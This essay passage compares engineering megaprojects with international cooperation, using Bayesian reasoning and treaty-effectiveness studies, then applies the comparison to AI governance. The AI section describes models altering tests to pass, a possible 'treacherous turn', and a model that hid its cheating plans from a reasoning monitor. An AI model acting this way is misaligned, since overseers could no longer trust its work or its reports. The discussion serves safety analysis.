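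The rules are less useful for predicting whether anyone can deliver or pay for a technology. The polio vaccine fits them well, but it can't help a child vaccinators can't reach. The rules have a similar gap on climate change. Sarewitz and Nelson thought governments should focus research on machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air rather than on clean energy. These machines fit the first two rules well, because engineers can measure each tonne they remove and nobody has to change how they live.

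Clean energy has so far done far better than air capture. Air-capture machines still remove less than one ten-thousandth of the carbon dioxide the world emits each year, while solar power has become cheap enough to compete on price in many places. A solar farm earns money from its customers, but a company that removes carbon dioxide from the air produces nothing that an individual customer needs. Somebody has to pay for every tonne removed, so air capture has the same free-rider problem as cutting emissions. Cheaper machines would reduce that problem but not eliminate it.

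Missile defense does badly on all three rules. In March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Interceptors can do that only if the enemy does not respond by adding decoys or more warheads, which are usually cheaper. Engineers can test an interceptor against one missile, but no test short of a war can show whether the whole system would stop thousands. Researchers also had no working defense against a large attack to improve. The government spent about $30 billion over the next decade without building Reagan's shield.

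The plan also got in the way of an agreement. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev discussed giving up all their nuclear weapons. The talks broke down because Gorbachev wanted to confine work on missile defense to laboratories and Reagan refused. Gorbachev dropped his demand the following year, which allowed the two countries to sign the INF Treaty. Some of Reagan's officials believed that fear of the plan had led the Soviet Union to negotiate in the first place.

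### Missions that many countries ran together

Sometimes countries agree to build something together. CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, built the Large Hadron Collider, which smashes particles together in a 27-kilometer ring. ITER, a reactor under construction in France, is meant to show that nuclear fusion can produce useful amounts of energy. The United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and European countries built the International Space Station. All three projects ran late and cost more than planned.

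| | Early plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Large Hadron Collider | Start in 2005 | Started in 2008, broke down after nine days and restarted in 2009; costs rose by about a fifth |
| ITER | Start in 2016, at a cost of about €5 billion | Under the 2024 schedule, research starts in 2034; the cost has passed €20 billion |
| International Space Station | A station within ten years of 1984, for about $8 billion | First part launched in 1998, main assembly finished in 2011; the cost passed $100 billion |

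CERN had the easiest politics. Twelve European countries founded it in 1954, when none could afford to match American laboratories on its own. Each member pays roughly in proportion to its national income, which settles most of the argument about who should pay. CERN's founding treaty also rules out military work and requires it to publish its results, so members have few secrets to protect from one another.

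ITER's seven members (the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States) mostly contribute parts instead of money. This helps hold the project together, because each government can spend its share at home and its companies learn how to build a fusion reactor. It also makes the engineering harder. In 2022 ITER found that sections of the reactor's vessel did not match closely enough to weld together as planned, and the repairs added to the project's delays.

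The members' hardest dispute was over where to build ITER. The engineers could have built it at either of the proposed sites, but for about eighteen months the European Union and Japan each insisted on its own. Japan gave way in 2005 in return for a share of Europe's contracts and a fifth of the staff posts, though it would pay only about a tenth of the cost. The dispute was like the one over the bill for the private road, and the two sides settled it with side payments.

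In June 1993 the House of Representatives voted to keep the Space Station by one vote, 216 to 215. President Clinton brought in Russia that year. His government wanted to give Russian rocket engineers work so that they would not sell their skills to countries that wanted missiles. Russia was short of money, and the United States agreed to pay it $400 million. Russia's main living module still arrived about two years late because the Russian government had not paid for the work on time. NASA could have replaced an American contractor that fell this far behind, but it could not easily replace Russia.

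American and Russian crews have lived on the International Space Station since November 2000, and they stayed after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The station depends on Russian engines and fuel to hold its orbit, while the American side supplies most of its electricity, so neither country could leave without endangering its own investment. CERN, which could manage without Russia, ended its cooperation agreement with the country in November 2024. Working together on the station did not prevent the war and has not led to wider cooperation in space. In 2011 Congress barred NASA from working directly with the Chinese government without special approval, and China launched the first part of its own station in 2021.

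## How much one kind of success says about another

We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a Moon landing should raise our hopes for a treaty, if we can estimate how much more likely the landing would be in a world where the treaty succeeds than in one where it fails. We have to estimate this because we can't rerun history to measure it.

### Updating on a Moon landing

The standard rule for changing a probability in the light of evidence is Bayes' theorem, after the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes. In its usual form it reads:

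P(A | E) = P(E | A) × P(A) / P(E)

Here A is a hypothesis, E is a piece of evidence, and P(A | E) is the probability that A is true given that E happened. Writing the same equation for "not A" and dividing one by the other makes P(E) cancel, which leaves the rule in its odds form:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20 percent gives odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio is P(E | A) divided by P(E | not A). For the job applicant's clean shirt, it was about 1.06.

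Suppose someone thinks a group of states has a 20 percent chance of reaching an effective agreement. They then learn that one of the states has landed people on the Moon, and judge this to be 1.2 times more likely if the states will reach such an agreement than if they won't. The odds of an agreement rise from 0.25 to 0.30, so the probability rises to 0.30 / 1.30, or about 23 percent.

Now suppose they learn instead that the states have let inspectors into one another's territory. They expect this in 60 of 100 cases where an effective agreement follows and in 20 of 100 where none does, a ratio of 3. The odds rise to 0.75 and the probability to about 43 percent.

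The Moon landing would make the agreement an even bet only if its likelihood ratio were 4, meaning that societies that fail at agreement would reach the Moon only a quarter as often as societies that succeed at it. That is hard to believe, because one government could pay for and carry out the landing alone.

### Why a second triumph adds less

The ratio is probably a little above one because landing on the Moon and keeping a treaty share some causes. Both are easier for a rich country whose government can collect taxes, hire competent officials and stick to a plan for years. A country with good engineers can also build satellites to check on its rivals.

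Technical skill can also make agreement less likely. A government that expects to win a race has less reason to negotiate an end to it. In 1946, Truman would not give up the atomic bombs his scientists had built, and Stalin would not stop his own scientists from building them. Nobody has measured how these effects compare, so 1.2 is a guess, and a careful person might choose 1.1 or even 0.9.

People who make the argument from the Moon landing often add other triumphs, such as the atomic bomb, the jet engine and the internet. If each were independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, ten of them would raise the probability of agreement from 20 to 61 percent. But they are not independent if the same wealth and capable governments made them all possible.

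Suppose governments are capable in 65 of every 100 worlds where the agreement succeeds, and in 50 of every 100 where it fails. A capable government succeeds at a given great project half the time, and other governments succeed one time in ten. The first project then succeeds with probability 0.36 in worlds where the agreement succeeds and 0.30 in worlds where it fails, again a ratio of 1.2.

| Number of triumphs | Chance of agreement if each triumph is separate evidence | Chance of agreement if they all depend on capable government |
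|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 26% | 24% |
| 3 | 30% | 24% |
| 10 | 61% | 25% |

Each triumph in the right-hand column makes it more certain that the government is capable. Once an observer is sure of that, the ratio is 65/50, or 1.3, and further triumphs can't raise it. An achievement linked to agreement in some other way would be stronger evidence. For example, eradicating smallpox required the help of many governments, so it is better evidence about cooperation than an eleventh feat of engineering would be.

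### Missions that fell short

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Teruji Thomas (2024) describes a man who looks for ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. Thomas explains that this is little or no evidence that the diet is healthy, because the man would probably have found ten such people even if it were not. If the man had picked ten young people at random and all of them had lived to 100, he would have learned a lot.

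The twentieth century was bound to contain a great technical achievement, so we learn very little from finding one. This problem applies to Apollo too. Kennedy named the goal eight years before anyone reached it, but the people who cite Apollo today chose it after it had succeeded, and other presidents and governments had also announced goals they could have chosen.

In January 1971 President Nixon asked Congress to fight cancer with the same "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon." Campaigners hoped for a cure by the country's bicentennial in 1976. Cancer turned out to be many diseases, and the American death rate from it, adjusted for age, was higher in 1991 than in 1971. The rate has since fallen by about a third, largely because fewer people smoke and partly because of earlier detection and better treatment.

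Fusion power has been late for even longer, and no fusion plant sells electricity yet. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades. In 1980 Congress passed a law that set a goal of a demonstration plant by about 2000, but Congress never provided the money, so part of the delay was political. In December 2022 an American laboratory got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, although its lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid.

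After Reagan's plan for a shield against thousands of missiles failed, the United States built a much smaller system to stop a few missiles from a country such as North Korea. Its interceptors have hit the target in about 12 of 21 tests, and the testers knew roughly when and where each target would appear.

The Soviet Union tried to land on the Moon too. Its government approved the program in August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech. The chief rocket designer, Sergei Korolev, quarreled with the leading engine builder, Valentin Glushko, about which fuel to use, and Glushko refused to build the engines Korolev wanted. Korolev's N1 rocket ended up with thirty smaller engines in its first stage, and the program never built a stand for test-firing the whole stage.

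All four launches of the N1, the Soviet Moon rocket, failed between 1969 and 1972. The second destroyed its launch pad 17 days before Apollo 11 landed. The government ended the program in 1974 and did not admit until 1989 that it had been trying to land a man on the Moon. For two decades, a member of the public who counted crewed Moon landing programs would have found only one, and it had succeeded.

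These failed programs mostly lacked conditions that helped Apollo and the bomb succeed. Scientists did not understand cancer or fusion well enough, an enemy can respond to a missile shield, and the Soviet designers had no one like Groves to overrule them. But a missing condition is easier to identify after a program has failed than before.

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large projects, has collected a broader sample of more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries since 1910, including dams, Olympic Games and nuclear power stations, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* His co-author Dan Gardner says in Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023) that just under half came in on budget and 8.5 percent were both on budget and on time. According to Thought Economics' *Only 8.5% of projects meet or exceed their time and budget expectations*, 0.5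 percent also delivered the benefits their sponsors had promised.

These figures measure how well planners predict, not whether engineers succeed. In December 1942 the Manhattan Project's managers expected it to cost about $400 million. It cost $2.2 billion, so Flyvbjerg would count the first atomic bomb as over budget. The James Webb Space Telescope went 450 percent over budget but works very well. Most projects in the database also use established methods to build useful things such as railways, and few have a single dramatic goal.

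Engineers often fail by their own standards, so it would be unfair to compare their best work with an average treaty. But they can usually try again. The Manhattan Project's leaders could drop the gun-type plutonium bomb and turn to implosion within days because no other party had to agree to the change.

### How well treaties work

Someone estimating the chance of a future agreement can start with past agreements instead of past engineering projects. Forecasters call a set of comparable past cases a reference class. In 2022, Poirier, Hoffman and their colleagues published the first attempt to pool the statistical research on what treaties achieve, which Poirier and Hoffman summarize in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*.

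Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* includes Hoffman's account of a ten-year effort. His team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured the effects of treaties between more than two countries. Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, an interview with Poirier, reports that only about 82 of these gave their results in enough detail to pool, and that the analysis covered 53 treaties.

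The studies measured very different things, including trade, child labor and pollution. To compare them, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of how far off the estimate could be by chance). If one treaty raised trade by 10 percent with a standard error of 2 percentage points, its score would be 5. If another cut pollution by 30 percent with a standard error of 20 percentage points, its score would be only 1.5, despite the larger estimated effect. The pooled scores therefore show how consistently treaties moved outcomes in the intended direction, not how many tons of pollution they cut or how many lives they saved.

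Only trade and finance treaties consistently had the effects their drafters intended. The team found no significant effect in the intended direction for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping or security. The worst result was for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the studies linked to more child labor. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for breaking them.

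These results fit the argument of Downs and his colleagues that most treaties require little of the states that sign them. They support it better than high compliance rates do, because most of the pooled studies tried to estimate what states would have done without the treaty.

The team also compared four features that treaties can have: rules on transparency, oversight, complaints and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, seemed to make treaties more effective. That agrees with Barrett's reasoning about penalties, but the evidence behind it is thin. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports how many of the treaties had enforcement rules:

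| Subject of treaty | Treaties studied | With enforcement rules |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 |
| Environment | 5 | 2 |
| Human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping and security | 28 | 0 |

Outside trade and finance, the case for enforcement rests on two environmental treaties, which may have done better for other reasons. For example, rich countries had so much to gain from protecting the ozone layer that a treaty like the Montreal Protocol would probably have looked successful even without penalties.

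Poirier told Nautilus that trade treaties worked whether or not they had enforcement rules. This is likely because a country that raises its tariffs can expect its partners to retaliate by raising theirs. But economists disagree about how much some trade treaties achieve. In 2004 Andrew Rose found little sign that members of the World Trade Organization traded more than other countries, though others have since found large effects using different methods.

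Poirier and Hoffman's title goes further than their evidence. An analysis may find no significant effect because it has too little data to detect one, and they acknowledge that many treaties may have had too few rigorous studies to show a benefit. With only five environmental treaties in the sample, that is a serious possibility.

Governments also choose which treaties to join. If those that sign would have behaved well anyway, comparing members with non-members can make a treaty look more effective than it is. Political scientists debated this problem in the case of a promise that members of the International Monetary Fund make not to restrict certain payments abroad. Jana von Stein argued that the promise mostly screened out governments that would not have kept it. In reply, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) argued that a treaty can both screen and constrain its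 members, and that selection explained little of the difference between the two sides' estimates.

Hoffman's team found the largest effects soon after governments signed a treaty, much smaller ones after ratification, and none after the treaty came into force. He and Poirier think the negotiations may change how governments behave. *Before ratification*, a study of trade agreements between rich and poor countries, offers a different explanation. It found that developing countries adopted emission standards for cars between signing and ratification because this helped win approval in the partner country. If governments often act early to secure a deal, a study that measures effects only from ratification will miss much of what the treaty did.

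The 53 treaties are also a small, nonrandom sample of more than 250,000. Poirier says in York University's *Do international treaties actually work?* that relatively few treaties have been evaluated. Researchers tend to study controversial treaties. Governments have run an international postal union since 1874, so successfully that almost nobody thinks of it as a treaty, and a sample with more agreements like that would show better results.

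But a sample of existing treaties also leaves out every negotiation that failed, such as the Baruch Plan and the six years of talks on inspections for biological weapons. Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* reports that UN talks on a plastics treaty broke down in August 2025 for the second time. The chance that states will reach an effective agreement depends on how often talks produce a treaty as well as how often treaties work, and the 2022 analysis covers only the second.

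This research gives good reason to start with higher expectations for a trade agreement than for a treaty on weapons or pollution. It does not provide a single percentage, and the 20 percent in the earlier example did not come from it.

### Humanity's whole record

An optimist can answer that treaties are too narrow a record, since people cooperate all the time without them. In his 1958 essay *I, Pencil*, the American writer Leonard Read pointed out that no single person knows how to make a pencil. Loggers, miners, chemists and shippers in many countries make one together. This is better evidence about coordination than Apollo, because no authority directs them all.

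Everyone who helps make the pencil in Leonard Read's "I, Pencil" gets paid for their part, a shop can refuse to hand one over to a customer who doesn't pay, and courts enforce the contracts along the way. The example therefore supports optimism about problems that people can solve by buying and selling, and it fits the good results of trade treaties. It gives less reason for optimism about climate change, because nobody can sell a stable climate to one customer and withhold it from another who doesn't pay.

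Optimists can also point to coordination problems that people solved after a long struggle. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and then pressed other governments to do the same. Ships carried enslaved Africans to Brazil until the 1850s, and the trade ended there only after the British navy began seizing slave ships in Brazilian harbors. This success took more than forty years and one country's overwhelming naval power. A problem with a deadline may not allow that much time, and when rivals are of similar strength, none may be able to force the others to comply.

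Anyone who appeals to the whole record should count the failures too. In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, a failed agreement that is three times as likely if states are bad at cooperating has a likelihood ratio of one third, which cancels a success with a ratio of 3. Counting the ozone treaty but leaving out the Baruch Plan will make someone more hopeful than the record warrants, and doing the reverse will make them too pessimistic.

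### Surviving the Cold War

The most important fact in the record is that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety, describes two reactions to this in *How good is humanity at coordination?* (2020). Some people see the accidents and false alarms as a "total mess". Others see the best possible outcome and take it as evidence that humanity handles dangerous technology well. Shlegeris leaned toward the first view.

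Survival is also a selected observation, since people who died in a nuclear war would not be here to discuss it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that history makes such disasters look rarer than they are, because they leave nobody to look back on them. In its strongest form, this argument implies that surviving the Cold War proves nothing. Even if humanity had destroyed itself in 99 percent of possible worlds, everyone still alive would be living in the other 1 percent. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* presents this version and disputes it.

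Thomas also thinks it is wrong. He imagines a Martian who watches the Earth for many generations and sees that volcanoes never wipe out life, though they might have. The Martian would exist either way, so she can reasonably conclude that fatal eruptions are rare. Thomas argues that a human who knows all the same facts has the same evidence about volcanoes, and that knowing "I am the human" adds nothing to it. People may be unable to observe their own extinction, but their survival is still evidence against a high risk. The selection effect is weaker in the nuclear case anyway, because a war in 1962 would have left many survivors to record it.

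Surviving a risk should change people's estimate of it more if they were unsure of that estimate beforehand. *Datasets that change the odds you exist* (Dynomight, 2024) starts from a 1 percent risk of nuclear war each year after the Cuban missile crisis, which gives about a 54 percent chance of getting through the next 62 years without one. After those 62 years without a war, someone who was very unsure about the 1 percent should lower their estimate to about 0.64 percent, while someone who was nearly certain of it should lower theirs only to 0.99 percent.

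If the yearly risk had been 0.1 percent, the chance of 62 peaceful years would have been 94 percent. That long a peace is therefore about 1.75 times as likely under the lower risk as under the higher one. This likelihood ratio is stronger evidence than the Moon landing in the first example, but it only supports the claim that the risk was low, whatever the reason. The superpowers may have avoided war because each was afraid of the other, as Weinberg believed, and fear would have kept the peace even if they had been very bad at making agreements.

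Close calls help separate good management from luck, and historians can count them without much worry about selection bias, because people survived to describe them. On September 26, 1983, Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, so he reported the warning as a false alarm. He was right; sunlight on clouds had set it off. Even if he had reported an attack, his superiors might not have launched anything, since they would probably have waited for ground radar to confirm it. Petrov later said that his colleagues were soldiers trained to follow orders, and that any of them would have raised the alarm.

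## Which parts of governing transformative AI are engineering

A better satellite would have spared Petrov his decision without ending the rivalry that made a false alarm so dangerous. Governing transformative AI, meaning AI able to change society and the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution, also involves both engineering and coordination problems. It has at least four parts, and engineers can do much more for some than for others.

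| Part of the task | Kind of problem | What engineers can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Aligning AI systems and protecting them from theft | Mostly technical; one strong effort could serve everyone | The methods themselves |
| Restraint among competing companies and states | Mutual restraint | Cheaper precautions, better ways to detect cheating |
| Preventing misuse | Limited by the weakest link | Safeguards in models, software repairs, faster vaccines |
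| Sharing the gains and losses | Distributive | Larger gains to share |

The risk of misuse depends on the least careful developer. If four companies train their models to refuse to help anyone make a deadly virus, a terrorist can still use a fifth company's model. Grey and Segerie (2025) warn in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, that one determined person with AI's help might do what used to take a team of experts.

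The last part is political almost by definition. If machines do much of the work people are now paid to do, the income goes to the machines' owners unless a legislature taxes it. An economist can estimate how much the tax would raise, but the owners will still lobby against it.

The parts also affect one another. Grey and Segerie treat races and coordination failures as amplifiers that make every other risk more likely. A company afraid of falling behind may release a model before finishing its tests.

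### Alignment as a mission

Alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, is the part of governing transformative AI that most resembles Apollo. A single company can pay for the research, direct the researchers and test the results on its own models without a rival's permission. The other conditions that helped Apollo and the bomb succeed apply less well to alignment.

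AI developers lack a clearly defined goal. Martin and Halina contrast the Trinity test with the search for general intelligence, where scientists who study animals still disagree about what counts as intelligence and how to test for it. Alignment is at least as hard to define. A company can check whether its model refuses to explain how to make nerve gas, but nobody can write down everything they would want from the model in every situation. So the company trains the model on what it can measure. Grey and Segerie describe one result, specification gaming, in which a system does what its instructions literally reward instead of what people wanted. For example, a model rewarded whenever its program passes a set of tests may learn to alter the tests.

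AI researchers also have less theory to work with. Martin and Halina point out that the bomb's designers could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics, while nobody understands the principles behind intelligence. They took this as a reason to doubt that a crash program could build general AI. Companies have since made great progress without the theory, mostly by training larger models on more data. The lack of theory matters more for alignment, because researchers who cannot explain why a model behaves well have little basis for predicting what it will do in untested situations.

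Researchers get quick feedback on ordinary faults in AI systems. They can ask a new model thousands of questions in an afternoon, retrain it and ask again. They cannot test this way for the fault that worries them most, a system that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to stop obeying, because a realistic test would mean giving it that power. After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA found the causes and flew astronauts in a new capsule within two years, but Grey and Segerie observe that humanity could not learn from a disaster it did not survive.

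Unlike uranium, an AI system can also react to attempts to control it. Grey and Segerie describe a "treacherous turn", in which a system appears aligned during training but shows different priorities after deployment. This can happen without malice, because training strengthens whatever behavior scores well, and a system that behaves well only during tests scores as highly as one that always does.

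Researchers have seen milder versions of this. In March 2025 an OpenAI team reported training a model on programming tasks while a second model read its written reasoning and penalized plans to cheat. The first model still cheated on some tasks but stopped writing down its plans. That September OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported a training method that cut one model's rate of covert rule-breaking from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. After the training, the model wrote more often that it was probably being tested, and the researchers could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement.

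Security is engineering too, but against human opponents. When a company protects the files that contain its model from one kind of attack, spies try another.

Alignment researchers can study a model in ways that arms negotiators could never study a foreign leader. They can copy it, run it in thousands of invented situations and examine the numbers inside it while it works. If they learn to tell from those numbers what a model is aiming at, it will matter much less whether the model behaves differently during tests.

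### How a race affects precautions

Even a company that knows how to make its AI safe may skip some of the work if it expects to lose to a rival. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used a simple model to calculate how much it would skip. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI:

- Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
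- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution).
- The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, because precautions slow it down.
- The winner's AI works with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

A team scores 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team builds a working AI, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

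Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Two teams, with e and μ both equal to 1, have each chosen a safety level of 0.5. If one of them cuts its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning is worth 0.5 more to it than losing, so it gains 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to fail, which also costs it 0.005. The gain and the loss cancel, so neither team wants to change. The general formula for the level at which teams settle is:

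s = μ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take every precaution.

In the example, each team wins half the time with an AI that works half the time, so its expected score is 0.25. If both took every precaution, each would expect 0.5, but either team could then raise its own expected score by taking fewer precautions. The teams are in much the same position as the households on the private road.

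The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Extra teams raise the risk here because a team that will probably lose anyway has less to fear from its own carelessness. Enmity between teams also raises the risk, because it makes losing more painful.

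Knowledge is dangerous because a narrow lead makes the leader careless only if the teams know how narrow it is. Suppose everyone knows that the leading team is 0.3 ahead of the second, and enmity is 0.5. The leader will choose a safety level of 0.6. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety level below 0.3, and would then expect a score of less than 0.3. If it lets the leader win, it expects 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. If the leader took any more care, the second team would have a reason to overtake it.

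However, when enmity is 0.5, the teams are safer if everyone knows every team's capability than if each knows only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than the speed gained by carelessness. With many teams, the winner is then likely to be a skilled one that did not need to take risks.

These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured the enmity between AI companies and the model ignores the customers a careless company may lose. In the model, teams learn about one another's skill but never about one another's precautions, so the result is not an argument against inspections that would reveal whether a rival was being careful.

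### Manhattan and Apollo proposals for AI

Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to merge. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in "IV. The Project", part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that the American government would bring about such a merger. He expected that by 2027 or 2028 the government would take charge of building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps through defense contracts like Boeing's, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

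Aschenbrenner thought that private companies could not keep Chinese spies from stealing their models, and that no chief executive should command anything so powerful. He also doubted that competing companies would slow down for safety, whereas one project with a clear lead could use some of that lead to take precautions. The race model gives this argument some support, because in the model, when the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader takes more precautions if its lead is larger.

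He wanted the winners to offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects, as the nuclear powers offered civilian reactors to countries that gave up the bomb. A weak country might accept, but a strong rival would have much the same reasons to refuse as Stalin had in 1946, because it would have to give up its own program and rely on the American government's promise.

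Aschenbrenner was not confident that the government would run the project well. He noted that in the early days of the bomb effort, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of federal money. Critics questioned whether the government would need to run the project at all. Armies depend on electricity, steel and computers, but governments buy these from private industry and keep secret only the last steps of making a weapon.

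The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress on how trade with China affects national security (*2024 Executive Summary*, 2024), made a similar proposal that November. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that the first of the commission's 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to win the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every mental task. The commission wanted multiyear contracts for AI companies and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for their supplies, the sort of help Groves had sought for the bomb in 1942. Critics pointed out that the recommendations did not mention AI safety or alignment.

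In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Lawfare, 2025), Matt Chessen, a former American diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer, agreed that the country needed a huge program but wanted to model it on Apollo. They estimated that a program as large as Apollo or the Manhattan Project, relative to the economy, would cost about $100 billion a year today. They thought AGI would be more like a general-purpose technology than a bomb, so the country that benefited most would be the one whose schools, hospitals and small firms learned to use it.

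They warned that copying the Manhattan Project could start "exactly the kind of militarized race the U.S. wants to avoid". The United States might also lose, because winning would depend on building power stations and data centers quickly, which China does very well. They also thought secrecy could turn the public against AI, as the association with weapons had turned people against nuclear power.

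Chessen and Martell's version of Apollo is friendlier than the real one, which was a contest with Moscow. They also want their program to secure American dominance in AI, so its civilian label may not reassure Chinese officials. The program would have seven objectives, from teaching people to use AI to expanding nuclear power, while Apollo had one.

In the race model, how a government presents its project could matter as much as merging teams. With five teams, an enmity of 0.5 and full knowledge of one another's capabilities, the chance of disaster is 67 percent. If the teams merge into one American and one Chinese project and enmity stays the same, the chance falls to 42 percent. If the merger also convinces each side that the other's victory would be as bad as a disaster, the chance returns to 67 percent.

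President Trump started a national AI program in November 2025, but its purpose is to speed up science. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Department of Energy was to combine federal data and supercomputers into one platform, train AI models on it and apply them to at least 20 challenges in fields such as fusion and biotechnology. *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reported that officials also compared the program's scale with Apollo's.

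The Genesis Mission is so far much smaller than the Manhattan Project. Washenko (2026), in *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*, put it at $5 billion, while the Manhattan Project cost $22 billion in 2008 dollars. By October 2026 the mission had a first-year group of 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), whereas Groves had one product to deliver on the Manhattan Project.

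*The Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, noted that the order relied on existing resources instead of new money, so some laboratories and research programs would lose out. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, has rejected reports that his office is diverting research funds (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The mission aims to double American scientific productivity in ten years, but scientists and officials have yet to agree on how to measure that productivity, so success will be hard to recognize.

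CSIS analysts expected AI to speed up discovery but thought it would be harder to get agencies, universities and companies to work together. For example, the department's own laboratories use different computer networks, and universities and companies hold much of the data. An executive order cannot make these institutions trust one another with it. The analysts concluded that if the mission fails, it will show that a famous comparison is no substitute for reforming institutions.

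### AI's scientific achievements and the speed of institutions

AI has already produced triumphs. AlphaFold, an AI system built by DeepMind, predicted the shapes of nearly all known proteins, a problem that CSIS says people had expected to take years of laboratory work. CSIS also describes a robot that ran 688 experiments in eight days, more than most doctoral students run in four years.

Predicting the shapes of proteins suited AI for some of the same reasons that building the atomic bomb suited Groves. Researchers agreed on what counted as a correct prediction and could check predictions against laboratory measurements, and predicting a protein's shape does not change it. Nobody stood to lose enough from a correct answer to obstruct the work. AlphaFold's success is strong evidence that AI can solve hard problems whose answers people can check, but like the Moon landing, it is weak evidence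 about whether rivals will restrain themselves.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They asked AI agents to do open-ended research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. The researchers call these first results and plan to repeat the test regularly as models improve. AI may become capable of these open-ended tasks before long.

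Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organizations change. In medicine, for example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years because of safety risks and regulations. Unlike many skeptics, they also ask how regulators could speed up trials without making them worse. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier Knight First Amendment Institute paper by two of them, presented a version of this view and counted even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

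They contrast their position with one they attribute to many AI executives, that superintelligence will overcome such obstacles and fit a century of progress into a few years. They add that some of the industry's fiercest critics share this assumption and therefore focus on slowing AI down.

Slow institutions delay harms less reliably than benefits. A hospital can't give patients a new drug until a regulator approves it, but a criminal can use AI to break into the hospital's computers without anyone's approval. Kapoor and colleagues respond partly by treating alignment as only one of several defenses and calling for much more work on resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents. Resilience makes misuse less of a weakest-link problem, because a country can repair its own software and stockpile its own vaccines even if a developer abroad is careless.

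### If researchers solved alignment

Optimists can grant nearly all of this and still argue that solving the technical part would shrink the rest. Apollo's rockets could not help design better rockets, but a capable AI system can work on alignment, and a company can run thousands of copies of it. Some alignment tasks have results that can be checked, such as finding a question that makes a model misbehave. AI is improving rapidly at tasks like these and may soon do much of this work.

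A solution that caused little delay would also reduce the pressure to skimp on safety. Teams in the race model skimp only because precautions slow them down. If precautions caused no delay, every team would take all of them in its own interest, however many rivals it had and however much it hated them. Cheap solar panels cut emissions without a treaty in the same way. Companies would also have commercial reasons to adopt the solution, since few customers want an AI that ignores instructions.

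Optimists can also argue that trustworthy AI systems could find and repair flaws in software before criminals exploited them. These systems could inspect a rival's laboratory and report only whether it was breaking an agreement. That would ease the trade-off between transparency and security that has blocked much arms control. AI could make countries so much richer that winners could compensate losers with a small part of their gains. On this view, past treaties are a poor guide because the governments that made them had no such help.

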